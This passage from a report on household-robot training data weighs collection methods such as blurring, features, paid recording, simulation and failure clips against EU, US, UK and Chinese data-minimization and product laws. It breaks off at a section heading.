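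Choosing recordings well can matter more than having many. Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes tests in which the company trained its folding model on subsets of its recordings, some chosen for quality and others chosen without regard to it.

| Share of recordings used | Success, chosen for quality | Success, chosen without regard to quality |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 75.6% | 43.8% |
| 25% | 87.9% | 53.6% |
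| 50% | 92.3% | 64.1% |

Training on the best eighth of the recordings produced a better model than training on half chosen without regard to quality. But the model trained on all the recordings had a success rate of 99.1%, so leaving data out still lowered success. Sunday could also look through its whole collection before choosing, whereas a robot would have to judge the quality of its recordings in the customer's home.

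### Removing people and details

Software can blur faces and screens before a clip leaves the robot. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2022), Yang, Yau and colleagues blurred the faces in a standard collection of more than a million photographs and trained image-recognition models on the blurred versions. Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for a household robot, but Sunday has done related work. Its recordings show human hands and arms, and Sunday's *ACT-1* (2025) describes software that alters the images and movements to look as if a robot had made them. A robot running a model trained on the altered recordings carried plates and cutlery to the dishwasher in Airbnb homes that were not in the training data. The software alters the appearance of the person making the recording, but Sunday doesn't mention removing anyone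 else in the room.

Blurring also depends on finding every face. Software that finds a face in 99% of frames still leaves it unblurred in about nine frames of a 30-second clip recorded at 30 frames a second. Tracking the face from one frame to the next would catch most of those. Blurring every screen would hide laptops, but also the microwave display that the robot has to read.

Lower resolution protects distant people better than close ones. The phone-packing fleet reached 98.3% success with images 224 pixels wide. If such an image covers a 90-degree view, it spans four meters at a distance of two meters, so a face 15 centimeters wide takes up

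(0.15 / 4) × 224 ≈ 8 pixels,

which is too few to recognize most people. At half a meter the same face is about 34 pixels wide, and a friend might well recognize it. Letters three millimeters high would be less than a pixel tall even at that distance, so the image would hide the text on a prescription. It would still show the pill organizer, the cot and the shape of the room. Makers can't lower image quality indefinitely, since Pohland and colleagues' robot succeeded somewhat less often with compressed images.

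Sound, location and time are easier to do without. A VLA doesn't normally train on sound, so the robot can turn a spoken request into text and delete the audio. Training requires the order of the frames but not the date, and without dates nobody can tell from a collection of clips that the living room is empty on Tuesdays. The server still receives the home's internet address with each clip, so the maker has to discard the address or receive clips through a relay that another company runs.

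The maker can also delete customers' clips within weeks. If its model needs a permanent collection of clips to keep all its skills, the maker could build one from recordings made in its own homes or by people paid to record.

### Features in place of images

A robot could process its images locally and upload only features, the numbers that the first part of its model calculates from each image. The server would train the rest of the model on these features. The first part would have to stay fixed, because if it changed, the features already uploaded would no longer match its output. Wang and colleagues kept it fixed in the live stage of their experiment, when they trained only the part that generates movements, but their robots still uploaded full episodes.

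Features can hold as much information as the picture, even though they look like meaningless numbers. One common type of image network divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches and describes each patch with 1,152 numbers. That makes about 295,000 numbers, compared with about 150,000 color values in the picture, so the network doesn't have to discard any details.

An attacker can turn features back into pictures by running many ordinary photographs through the same network and training a second network to reconstruct the photographs from their features. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) recovered colors and rough outlines even from the last layers of an image classifier, which keep less detail than the early ones. A robot maker already has the network that produced the features. Uploading features would therefore stop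 a contractor from browsing pictures of bedrooms, but it would do little to stop the maker, or an intruder who had also stolen the model, from reconstructing them.

Point clouds can also be turned back into images. Some navigation software stores a set of points in space, each with a short numerical description of how its surroundings look, and later uses them to locate a camera. Developers would delete the original photographs to protect privacy. Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues trained a network that turned such points into color images of the scene, including views from places where no camera had been (*Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions*, 2019).

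Other researchers then proposed replacing each point with a line that passes through it in a random direction, which hides the point's position along the line. In *How Privacy-Preserving Are Line Clouds?*, Chelani, Kahl and Sattler (2021) found that software could still estimate the positions of many points, because the lines of neighboring points pass close to one another. A maker that stores features or point clouds should probably protect them as carefully as video, at least until outside researchers have tried and failed to reverse them.

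### Paying other people to record

Figure buys varied video on a large scale. In August 2026 it publicly launched Index, an app that pays people to film themselves doing ordinary tasks. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that in four months of quiet testing, people uploaded more than 16 million videos and earned $15 million. More than 44,000 people used the app each week. They uploaded about 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, which is nearly seven hours a week per person.

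Every thousand hours of Index video covers 116 different environments, an average of less than nine hours in each. A home robot that recorded four hours a day would exceed that average on its third day. Figure's software also discards segments that look too much like ones it has already accepted, so Figure would presumably have little use for repeated recordings of the same chore in a customer's home.

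Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to find out what the videos teach a robot, its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced in September. Robots running a new model, Helix 2.5, tried to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds there without any training on those homes. According to *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 极客公园, they succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. They made the bed in 67% of trials, folded all four towels in 62% and put away every toy in 40%.

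A version without the Index videos succeeded in only about 9%. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* explains that both versions had the same design and the same additional data on the three chores, which Figure had collected elsewhere. The videos therefore account for the difference. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, so the model had learned something more general than how to do those chores.

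A robot that fails 44% of the time isn't ready to sell. Tony Zhao, chief executive of Sunday, a direct competitor, responded that useful work requires reliability as well as generalization. The 极客公园 article adds that the rented homes still looked a lot like 30 well-lit showrooms.

Sunday has made much more progress with a single chore. The people who record data for it wear gloves with the same shape and sensors as Memo's hands, which makes human movements easier to convert into robot movements. Each glove costs about $200 to make, according to IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026). Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that Sunday had collected about ten million episodes from more than 500 homes.

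Trained without the glove recordings, Sunday's model folded clothes in 96% of trials in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. Trained with all of them, it succeeded in all 50 trials in each type of setting. In a larger test in unfamiliar homes, it completed 778 of 785 folds.

The trial with families followed in fall 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Memo folded 1,860 garments over several weeks and worked without remote control 99.8% of the time. That figure measures working time, not how many folds failed. It is unclear what Memo recorded in those homes, but the remote help would have required a live view into them.

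Makers that train on human video still need robot recordings. Physical Intelligence found that its models could learn from human video only after training on a large and varied set of robot data. But the robots that collect this data don't have to belong to customers. The training data for π0.5 included recordings from fixed robot arms placed in many other homes, and Physical Intelligence reports that leaving out these recordings lowered the success rate on one set of tests from 83% to 57%.

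Recording elsewhere does not always remove the need for home maps. Sunday trained its earlier model, ACT-1, with three-dimensional maps of many homes, and its robot Memo needed a map of each new home to find the dishwasher. But the training maps can come from people who agreed to supply them, and the customer's own map could stay on the robot.

### Simulation and generated video

Simulation requires no recordings of anyone's home, and it works well for some skills. Figure trained the lowest layer of Helix 02, which controls the robot's basic body movements, entirely in simulation. It ran more than 200,000 virtual environments at once, and the trained layer worked on real robots. Handling objects is harder to simulate, as Duan and colleagues' tests with colored cubes showed.

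1X trained its world model, which predicts what a scene will look like next, on existing internet video and then on robot recordings. According to 1X (2026), when NEO is given a request, the world model generates a video of the robot doing the job, and a second model works out which movements would produce that video. In demonstrations, NEO opened a sliding door, ironed a shirt and brushed someone's hair, although its data contained no examples of those tasks.

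1X gave no success rates, so it's hard to tell how often this works. The company also presents the world model as a way for NEO to collect its own training data. The model could therefore lead to more recording in customers' homes, even though it reduces the need for human demonstrations.

### Failures that only deployed robots record

A person with a camera can show how to load a dishwasher, but not how a robot fails at it, such as by dropping a glass because a fingertip sensor has worn out or stopping halfway because the network is slow. Sunday attributes its remaining errors to difficult cases and to failures that appear only after a robot has worked repeatedly in the real world. It corrects such faults by training on robots on its own premises and reports that the improvements carry over to unfamiliar homes.

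This could require very little video from customers' homes. If Memo failed as rarely in the 20 homes as it had in Sunday's tests, 1,860 garments would have produced about 17 failures. Thirty seconds of video around each failure would total eight and a half minutes, out of about 72 hours of folding at Memo's average speed in those tests.

Less reliable robots would send more clips. Figure's robots failed in 183 of 420 trials, so a failure trigger would have gone off in almost half of them. Sending only failures therefore protects owners least in the first years, when robots fail most often. During that period, a maker can find most of the common faults in homes it rents, as Figure did, before it sells to families. Thirty rented homes would probably miss a jam that happens once in 10,000 loads, so a maker needs clips from a large fleet to find faults that rare.

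### Whose homes end up on video?

Recording elsewhere puts the cameras in other people's homes, and some of those people are much poorer than the customers. Hadid (2026), in *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India*, reports that people across India film their own housework for developers of household robots. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, describes an industry in China that is mobilizing large numbers of people to collect robot data.

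The Chinese supplier Mifeng signed up 20,000 people in a month-long test of a platform for recording in homes, shops, restaurants and factories (The Beijing News, 2026, *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*). Its chief executive said that most robot companies were talking about 10,000 hours of data in early 2025, and that some customers now ask for 10 million. In San Francisco, the startup Memories.ai pays people to wear a small camera on the head, chest or wrist. Its network recorded more than a million hours in the first month, according to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026).

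One objection is that buyers of a $20,000 robot would keep their privacy because people with less money had sold theirs. Figure's payments are also low, at about 94 cents per uploaded video.

Defenders of paid recording can reply that these people agreed to it and earn money from it. Someone who films a chore chooses when to turn on the camera and can put away any letters first. A customer whose robot uploads everything has a camera in the house for hours at a time and also pays for the robot. The people who wear Sunday's gloves may not be paid, though, since IT之家 calls them volunteers.

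Paying people to record their homes seems fairer than recording customers by default when the person paid is an adult who lives alone and understands the terms. The case for paying is weaker when someone needs the money so badly that they would accept almost any terms, though they wouldn't be better off if makers stopped buying the videos.

The terms for Index's paid recorders are hard to judge. Figure's general privacy policy took effect in January 2026, before Index launched publicly, and doesn't mention paid recorders. If it applies to them, its open-ended retention period and transfer clause cover their videos. The access and deletion rights it describes depend on US state law, but Index has users in 108 countries. Index may have separate terms that fill these gaps. People thinking of signing up should check whether they can withdraw a video after Figure has paid for it, and what happens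 to models already trained on it.

Payment also does nothing for other people who appear in the recordings. Shao warns that these can include coworkers and passersby. Figure suggests that people film themselves serving guests at a café, and those guests may not know that a robot maker will receive the video. Figure lists five steps for processing uploads: filtering, fraud review, removing duplicates, rebalancing and adding captions. It doesn't mention blurring or checking that others in the video agreed, and its analysts watch samples to catch cheating. Households can also book someone to help with chores while recording, which brings a stranger with a camera into the home, much as Tau's robots do.

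Tenants may find it hard to refuse to be filmed if their landlord has invested in the company making the robots. Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 residential units, has invested in Figure and agreed to let it film people in its buildings. Figure taught its robots to navigate using video from Brookfield homes, which it describes as "collected passively" while people went about their tasks. When Figure announced the agreement, which also covers offices and warehouses, it didn't say whether tenants live in the homes it films or how they would consent. Tenants have little to worry about if Figure sends its own staff into empty apartments.

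Most of the filters for customers' robots would work for paid recorders too. An app could blur bystanders on the phone before uploading anything and ask every adult in the household to agree. Makers also have a practical reason to pay for recordings in the kinds of homes where they sell robots, since video from a kitchen without a dishwasher is little help in training a robot to load one.

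## What do data-minimization laws let makers collect for training?

A maker that can buy recordings of other people's housework will find it harder to argue in court that it needs video from its customers. Suppose a maker wants to upload everything its robots film in customers' kitchens, keep the video on its servers and use it to improve a shared model. In the EU, it would probably have to ask each owner first, and it might have to collect only some of the video even from those who agree. The result would probably be similar under Maryland's law. In most other American states with privacy laws, a clear notice might be enough unless the video contains sensitive data.

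### One kitchen under the GDPR

The main EU law is the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, which covers information about anyone who can be identified. That normally includes people in kitchen video. The GDPR's household exemption can cover an owner who checks on the robot from work, but not the maker, because the law still applies to companies that "provide the means for processing personal data" in a household. Owners can lose the exemption too, as in *Ryneš* (2014), where the EU's Court of Justice refused it to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

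Companies may collect data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". The phrase "product development" in Figure's policy is probably too vague. In an opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together national privacy regulators, expects companies to explain what type of model they are building and what it should do. A maker would also normally need the owner's consent again to train on video recorded for another purpose, such as letting a remote worker watch the kitchen to free a stuck plate.

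The maker also needs a legal basis for training on the video. Its contract with the owner covers using the camera to do the dishes, but EU regulators generally don't accept that a company must improve its product to perform an existing contract. That leaves consent or the maker's "legitimate interests", which must outweigh the interests of the people in the video. In *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice accepted that product improvement can be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this could justify Facebook's data collection, given the scale of the collection and what users could reasonably expect, particularly if the user was a child. The same doubts would apply to continuous video from inside a home.

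Even a maker with a strong legitimate interest would probably need the owner's consent to copy the video. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, requires consent to read information from a user's internet-connected device unless doing so is strictly necessary for a service the user requested. Training a future model isn't strictly necessary for a requested service such as washing dishes.

Under the GDPR, consent must be an active choice, not "silence, pre-ticked boxes or inactivity". A training setting that is on until the owner turns it off, as 1X describes for NEO, would not count as consent. A maker also usually could not refuse to sell the robot to people who decline. Tau's offer of cheap cleaning in exchange for footage would be hard to defend in Europe, at least without a similar service for people who don't want to supply training data.

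A maker that asks customers for permission to collect video will not get it from all of them, but it may get enough for training. If owners agreed at the rate in TechRadar's informal poll, about 5.5%, a fleet of 10,000 robots would supply video from about 550 homes, more than five times the number of locations in the π0.5 experiment. These volunteers might have tidier or more expensive kitchens than other customers, so the maker might need to pay for recordings in other kinds of homes.

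### Guests, children and pill organizers

An owner's consent doesn't cover a visiting friend. The maker could ask the friend for consent, or it could rely on legitimate interests and blur everyone before upload, which would leave little privacy risk to weigh against those interests. The maker must also tell people that it is recording them, normally at the time. A privacy policy in the owner's app doesn't inform visitors, but a visible light and a short spoken notice might.

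Children get extra protection under the GDPR, which mentions them specifically in its rule on legitimate interests and notes that they may be less aware of the risks. Parents can generally decide for their own children but not for their children's friends, so a maker can't rely on one parent to accept the terms for everyone under 18 who enters the house.

Data about health, religion and some other subjects is covered by stricter rules, under which legitimate interests are not enough to justify collecting it. A kitchen video may show a pill organizer or a religious calendar. In the *Meta* case, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects a batch of data without separating it, one sensitive item can bring the whole batch under the stricter rules. A maker would have trouble avoiding this if it uploaded whole days of video, but it could at least check 30-second clips before uploading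 them.

The GDPR treats images of faces as biometric data only when software processes them in a way that can identify a particular person. Ordinary video of a face therefore doesn't automatically count, but a face template does. Ynetnews reports that 1X uses selective blurring. If that relies on face recognition, it could trigger the stricter rules for biometric data, which blurring everyone avoids.

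### Is raw video necessary?

The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". A maker may struggle to show that it needs raw video if federated learning or filtered clips work nearly as well.

The EDPB asks regulators to consider whether a less intrusive method could achieve the purpose "just as effectively". A maker whose purpose is to build a robot that reliably puts wineglasses away can argue that federated training isn't as effective as pooled training, because it did clearly worse on physical arms at separate sites.

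A footnote to the same opinion quotes a standard that would be harder for makers to meet. It comes from *Huber* (2008), a case about Germany's central register of foreign residents. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the court, preferred local registers even if the central one was more effective or convenient. He wrote of the alternative that "it is enough for it to be able to perform adequately". Applied to robots, the standard would favor federated learning if it produced an adequate robot, even if pooling data produced a better one.

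The Court of Justice did not go as far as its adviser in *Huber*. It accepted that a central register could be necessary if centralizing the data helped authorities apply the law more effectively and the register held only the data they needed for that. The case concerned a government register, so neither standard applies directly to a company. Still, the judgment gives makers some support for storing data centrally, but very little for collecting large amounts of it. Even if a maker proves that it has to pool recordings, it still has to show why it needs them from every customer throughout the day.

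The maker's case is weakest on that second point. The law allows comparison with alternatives other than federated learning. Sunday's robot folded laundry for 20 families without any training on their rooms, and a maker could also use volunteers, people paid to record, or short clips of failures. For a common chore, these alternatives make it hard to call continuous recording necessary. The case for uploading a short clip of a rare jam is much stronger, because no one can stage a fault that engineers don't yet know about.

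Under the GDPR, a company must be able to demonstrate that it complies, so the maker has to show that federated learning would have fallen short, and a regulator doesn't have to prove that it would have worked. If the maker relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis and someone objects for reasons specific to their situation, the maker must stop using that person's data unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

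A maker can't measure the benefit of raw home video without collecting some, but it could start by asking a few hundred owners for recordings. It could train one copy of a model on the pooled videos and another with federated learning, then compare the two in homes not used in training. It could also repeat the pooled training with only half the homes to see how much the other half had added. This would cost much less than building a fleet of robots.

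Suppose the test showed that all-day video from every customer raised success at loading dishes from 97% to 98%. Under a strict reading of "just as effectively", the video would be necessary. But the maker must still weigh its interests against its customers', and a regulator could conclude that one fewer failure in every hundred loads didn't justify filming thousands of families. The improvement would count for much more if those failures were knives dropped near children.

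The maker must do this work before it starts collecting data. New technology likely to create a high risk requires an impact assessment covering necessity, the risks to people and the measures to reduce them. If the remaining risk is high, the maker must consult its regulator, which has up to eight weeks to reply and can take six more. The GDPR also requires products, by default, to collect and process only necessary data and keep it no longer than necessary. No regulator appears to have published a decision applying these rules to training household robots, so the outcome in a close case is uncertain.

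### Rules for the robot as a product

Two newer EU laws cover data that may fall outside the GDPR, such as motor temperatures or a floor plan that can't be linked to anyone.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users a right to data from their connected products. Makers must provide readily available data free of charge and, where feasible, continuously. Products that reach the market after September 12, 2026 must be designed so that users can access this data. Before the sale, the seller must explain what types of data the robot can generate, roughly how much, whether the data is stored on the device or a remote server, and for how long. European buyers should therefore get some of the information missing from Figure's and 1X's policies.

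The Data Act also bars a maker from using non-personal data from the robot, such as fault counts, without a contract with the user. The GDPR still governs personal data, and the Data Act provides no separate permission to train on it. It also does not require makers to store data that the robot would otherwise discard.

Access to a robot's data can create privacy problems. An owner may ask the maker to send the data to another company, which may use it to offer repairs but not to develop a competing robot. If the data shows a housemate, the maker needs a legal basis before giving it to the owner or anyone else. It is also not entirely clear how much kitchen video the right of access covers. The Act's preamble excludes audiovisual content that people record, but the preamble was written more with cameras and televisions in mind than robots that film in order to work.

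The Cyber Resilience Act, most of which applies from December 11, 2027, sets security requirements for products with digital parts. It requires products to process only data, "personal or other", that is necessary for their intended purpose. This covers anonymous floor plans as well as images of faces. The manufacturer defines the intended purpose in its instructions and advertising, so a maker might describe its product as "a robot that learns from every home" and argue that training is part of the purpose. Market regulators would have to decide whether to accept that argument for a robot that people buy to do chores.

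### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may make it easier to train AI without consent. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU digital laws in November 2025. One new article would have let companies rely on legitimate interests for AI training. Member states opposed it in a draft dated April 15, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* that a May 21 draft brought the idea back. On October 21, the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed on a negotiating position.

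According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), that position would let a company use personal data to develop or operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, and people would keep their right to object. Sensitive data could appear in training material only incidentally. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from others. A maker whose robot incidentally recorded health data, for example by filming a pill organizer, would be better off legally than it is now.

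Critics and supporters disagree about how much weighing of interests would remain. The Austrian privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the text would automatically treat companies' interests as stronger, and that the listed safeguards already apply. Cornelißen thinks the ordinary weighing would continue, because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. If noyb is right, guests would lose most of their protection against appearing in training video.

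A maker could still need the owner's permission to copy video from the robot, even if the GDPR no longer prevented it, because the Council kept the ePrivacy rule on reading data from devices. None of the exceptions Cornelißen lists, such as audience measurement and device security, covers AI training.

None of this is law yet, and a maker designing a robot for 2027 would be unwise to count on the change. Parliament expects to agree on its position in February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, and must then negotiate with the Council. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the parties far apart in October. On November 19 a coalition was still urging lawmakers not to sacrifice people's rights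 (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

### American states

American privacy laws differ mostly in who decides the purpose for which data is needed, and in many states the company does. Privacy advocates object to such rules because a company can collect data for almost any reason it discloses in a privacy notice, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025). Virginia's law works this way and also exempts internal research to improve products. A robot maker there could disclose that it trains on kitchen video and then collect what the training requires, although it needs consent for sensitive data.

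Maryland instead lets a company collect only what is "reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a specific product or service" requested by the person whose data it collects. *Maryland Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (Byte Back, 2024) calls Maryland the first state to add such a rule to this type of privacy law. The law took effect in October 2025 and became enforceable in April 2026, according to *What You Need to Know About Maryland's New Data Privacy Law* (Manohar and Grimm, 2025).

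Someone who buys a robot to load the dishwasher has not obviously asked the maker to improve a model for other customers. The maker could reply that customers expect regular improvements and that the robot would get worse without them, for example when manufacturers change their dishwasher racks. That is a fair argument for collecting some data, but a much weaker one for recording video all day, since the robot can receive improvements developed from other people's recordings.

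Read literally, Maryland's rule would forbid a maker to collect any personal data about guests, even a few seconds in the background, because they have not requested a product. A court would probably look for a more practical reading, but blurring guests before upload would be safer. The standard is stricter for sensitive data, which a company may collect only if it is strictly necessary for the requested product. Sensitive data includes data about a child under 13 if the company has reason to know the child's age. A company whose robot labels a cot has some reason to know that a child in the home is under 13.

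In 2025, the Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 1365* proposed tying the limit on data collection to the company's purposes instead of the product the customer requested. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025), a civil liberties group, opposed this as a fundamental weakening of the law. Under the change, a robot maker would only have to describe training to the customer rather than justify it.

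Small makers may be exempt from both versions. Maryland's law generally applies to companies that handle the data of at least 35,000 state residents a year, or 10,000 if they get a large share of their revenue from selling data. A startup with 500 robots in Maryland would probably fall below those thresholds, even if its robots recorded more about each person than a shopping website does.

California falls between the two approaches. Its rules, reproduced in Prighter's *Restrictions on the Collection and Use of Personal Information*, require a purpose "consistent with the reasonable expectations of the consumer(s)" or another disclosed purpose that fits the context. A prominent screen during setup could make training an expected use, but a sentence deep in the privacy policy probably couldn't. The collection must also be necessary and proportionate, so the maker would have to consider the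 minimum data it needs and the possible harm to people. If training didn't meet the purpose requirement, the maker could still ask for consent.

| Approach | What limits collection | All-day kitchen video for training |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | The product the customer requested | Hard to justify |
| California | Reasonable expectations and proportionality | Possible with prominent notice, but the amount is open to challenge |
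| Virginia and similar states | Purposes the company discloses | Usually possible; sensitive data needs consent |

California's updated privacy rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), took effect on January 1. They add extensive new duties to assess risks, according to Francis and Gluck's *CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (2025). A maker that handles sensitive information will generally have to write a risk assessment, and has until the end of 2027 to do so for processing that it began before 2026. Maryland also requires assessments for risky processing, and the Maryland General Assembly made violations enforceable as unfair or deceptive trade practices.

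Breaking state biometric laws can be expensive. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires written notice and a written release before a company collects a scan of someone's face geometry or a voiceprint. Robot owners and their guests can sue for $1,000 per negligent violation and $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. If 1,000 robots in Illinois each learned to recognize ten people without permission, the maker could owe $10 million even if it was only negligent.

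These laws usually don't cover ordinary video. According to a summary by the technology trade group CCIA (2024), Maryland's definition of biometric data excludes video and data generated from it, unless the company generates that data to identify a specific person. A maker can therefore avoid much of the legal risk by not using facial recognition, though video of someone's kitchen is just as revealing without it.

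### Britain and China

Britain kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) as national law after leaving the EU, and now amends its own version. That version still requires data minimization and the weighing of legitimate interests. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 exempts some interests from this weighing, such as preventing crime, but not commercial AI training. The Act also confirms that scientific research can be commercial, so a maker might try to describe its training as research, which has looser rules on reusing data, though it's doubtful that routine product development would qualify.

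China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 limits collection to the minimum needed for a clear purpose. The law does not recognize legitimate interests as a general basis for using personal data, so a maker that wants customers' video for training would normally need consent. The maker would need separate consent for sensitive information, which includes all data about children under 14. It could not refuse service to people who declined unless the data was necessary for that service.

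The country's 2021 rules on data from cars are a closer model for robots. Under them, carmakers should process data inside the vehicle unless sending it out is really necessary, and leave collection off by default. If a car has to film pedestrians for safety, without being able to get their consent, and the maker sends the images out of the car, it must anonymize them, for instance by deleting the frames or obscuring the faces. Home robots film guests in much the same way. The rules don't apply to these robots, but regulators could write similar ones with few changes.

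### Robots at work

Staff can rarely consent to appear in training video, because consent is generally invalid under the GDPR where there is a clear imbalance of power. The employer and the robot maker would usually need to rely on legitimate interests instead and show that the recording is necessary. Filming a robot's hands and the box it is packing is easier to defend than filming the whole aisle.

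Works councils, which represent employees inside a company, can have more influence than any individual. In Germany, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behavior or performance. Courts look at what the technology can do, so the employer needs this agreement even if the cameras are only for the robot. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council could insist that the video never reach supervisors, or that the maker delete it after a month. It can't agree to less protection than the GDPR provides, as the Court of Justice confirmed in 2024.

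Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned companies from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. For example, a robot may not assess whether a worker seems bored, though it may detect that she is standing too close. This matters for platforms like AGIBOT's, which lists facial features and tone of voice among the data it collects. The ban covers inferring emotions, so it doesn't stop a maker from storing the video. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced changes in June that simplified other parts of the law but kept its main provisions.

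Workers could find it harder to discover misuse of their data if the Digital Omnibus passes. Turki (2026), in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have requested their own data to defend their rights at work, and a warehouse worker could do the same to find out whether robot video had contributed to a dismissal.

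In the United States, who is protected depends on the state. California's privacy law covers employees, but Maryland's excludes people acting in an employment context. A nanny filmed by a family's robot in Maryland may therefore have less protection than a dinner guest.

### Records that safety law requires

The best argument for keeping recordings is that a maker needs them to find out why its robot hurt someone. If a robot spills boiling water on its owner, the cause could be a worn gripper, a bad update or a child who bumped the robot's arm. Without video and sensor data, nobody may ever know which. The owner needs that evidence as much as the maker does.

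EU law gives a maker's legal team more reason to prefer keeping all the data. From December 9, 2026, a new Product Liability Directive applies to products newly placed on the market and treats software as a product. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence it has, and presume the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. Injured people can generally bring claims for up to ten years after the product went on sale. The General Product Safety Regulation also requires makers to investigate complaints and accidents.

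But these laws require much less than that, and none requires a maker to store recordings of ordinary home life, such as a customer's dinners. The duty to disclose covers only evidence a company has, although a maker without records might struggle to defend itself. The product safety rules allow the complaints register to contain only the personal data needed to investigate complaints, for no more than five years. For workplace robots, the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 20, 2027, will require some self-learning machines to record how their safety software made decisions and to keep those records for a year, solely to show authorities that the machine complies.

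A record kept for safety does not automatically become training data. The GDPR allows processing to meet a legal obligation only as far as the obligation requires, and training a better dishwasher-loading model is a different purpose. A maker that wants to use an accident clip for both safety records and training needs a legal basis for each. Owners may well agree to the training use, since few people who have been hurt in an accident want it to happen to someone else.

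A recorder like the ones in cars could limit the conflict. New cars in the EU carry an event recorder that saves a few seconds of technical data around a crash. A robot would need to keep its data for longer, because it might leave a stove on and cause a fire an hour later. At the rate used earlier, 14 days of video from a robot that works four hours a day comes to 378 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. The robot could encrypt the video, overwrite it after two weeks and release it only if the owner reported an accident or a court ordered it. A severe fire might destroy the drive, so the robot could also upload a small log of its movements and software version.

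This arrangement is less helpful when the fault lies in what the model learned. To explain why a robot mistook a glass door for an opening, engineers may need to examine the recordings used to train it, possibly years later. A maker therefore has good reason to keep its training data for as long as robots use the resulting model. It also has reason to train on recordings from people who agreed to long storage, because otherwise a customer's later deletion request would put its need for safety records in conflict with its privacy duties.

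## Are model updates and trained models personal data?

In the EU, a model update from one home is probably personal data, but a sum of thousands of updates with enough added noise probably isn't. Whether a trained model is personal data depends on what people can extract from it. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, so a maker can keep it indefinitely and doesn't have to erase it when an owner asks. If the updates and the model are personal data, the maker still has legal duties to owners, even though federated learning lowers their risk.

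Even if the updates were anonymous, the maker would still have some of those duties. To train at home, the robot has to process video of people, and the maker decides how and why it does so. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a company that makes those decisions can be legally responsible even if it never has access to the data. The maker would therefore still need a legal basis for training in the home and would have to tell people about it.

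### Who has to be able to identify someone?

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, define information as personal data if it relates to a person and someone can identify that person by means "reasonably likely to be used". Identifying people doesn't require their names, only telling them apart from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. For data to be anonymous, the chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero.

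The same data can be personal for one company and anonymous for another. After a Spanish bank failed in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) collected comments from shareholders and creditors. datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains that the SRB replaced their names with codes that only it could link back to them. The SRB then passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court of Justice held that coded data need not be personal "in all cases and for every person", as quoted in Kennedys' *What a key CJEU data ruling means for cross-border transfers*.

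That didn't excuse the SRB from telling people about Deloitte. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the Court judged this duty from the SRB's viewpoint at the time it collected the comments, and the SRB knew who had written them. Likewise, coded updates that a robot maker sends to an independent university may be anonymous for the university, but the maker still has to tell owners where the updates go. If the maker instead hires a contractor to combine updates, the EDPB would judge whether the data is personal from the maker's viewpoint for both companies.

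The European Commission wanted to narrow the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus. White reports that member states rejected this in their October position, keeping the existing definition and adding wording on coded data. The EDPB's guidelines could also change following a public consultation, which ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

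### One home's update

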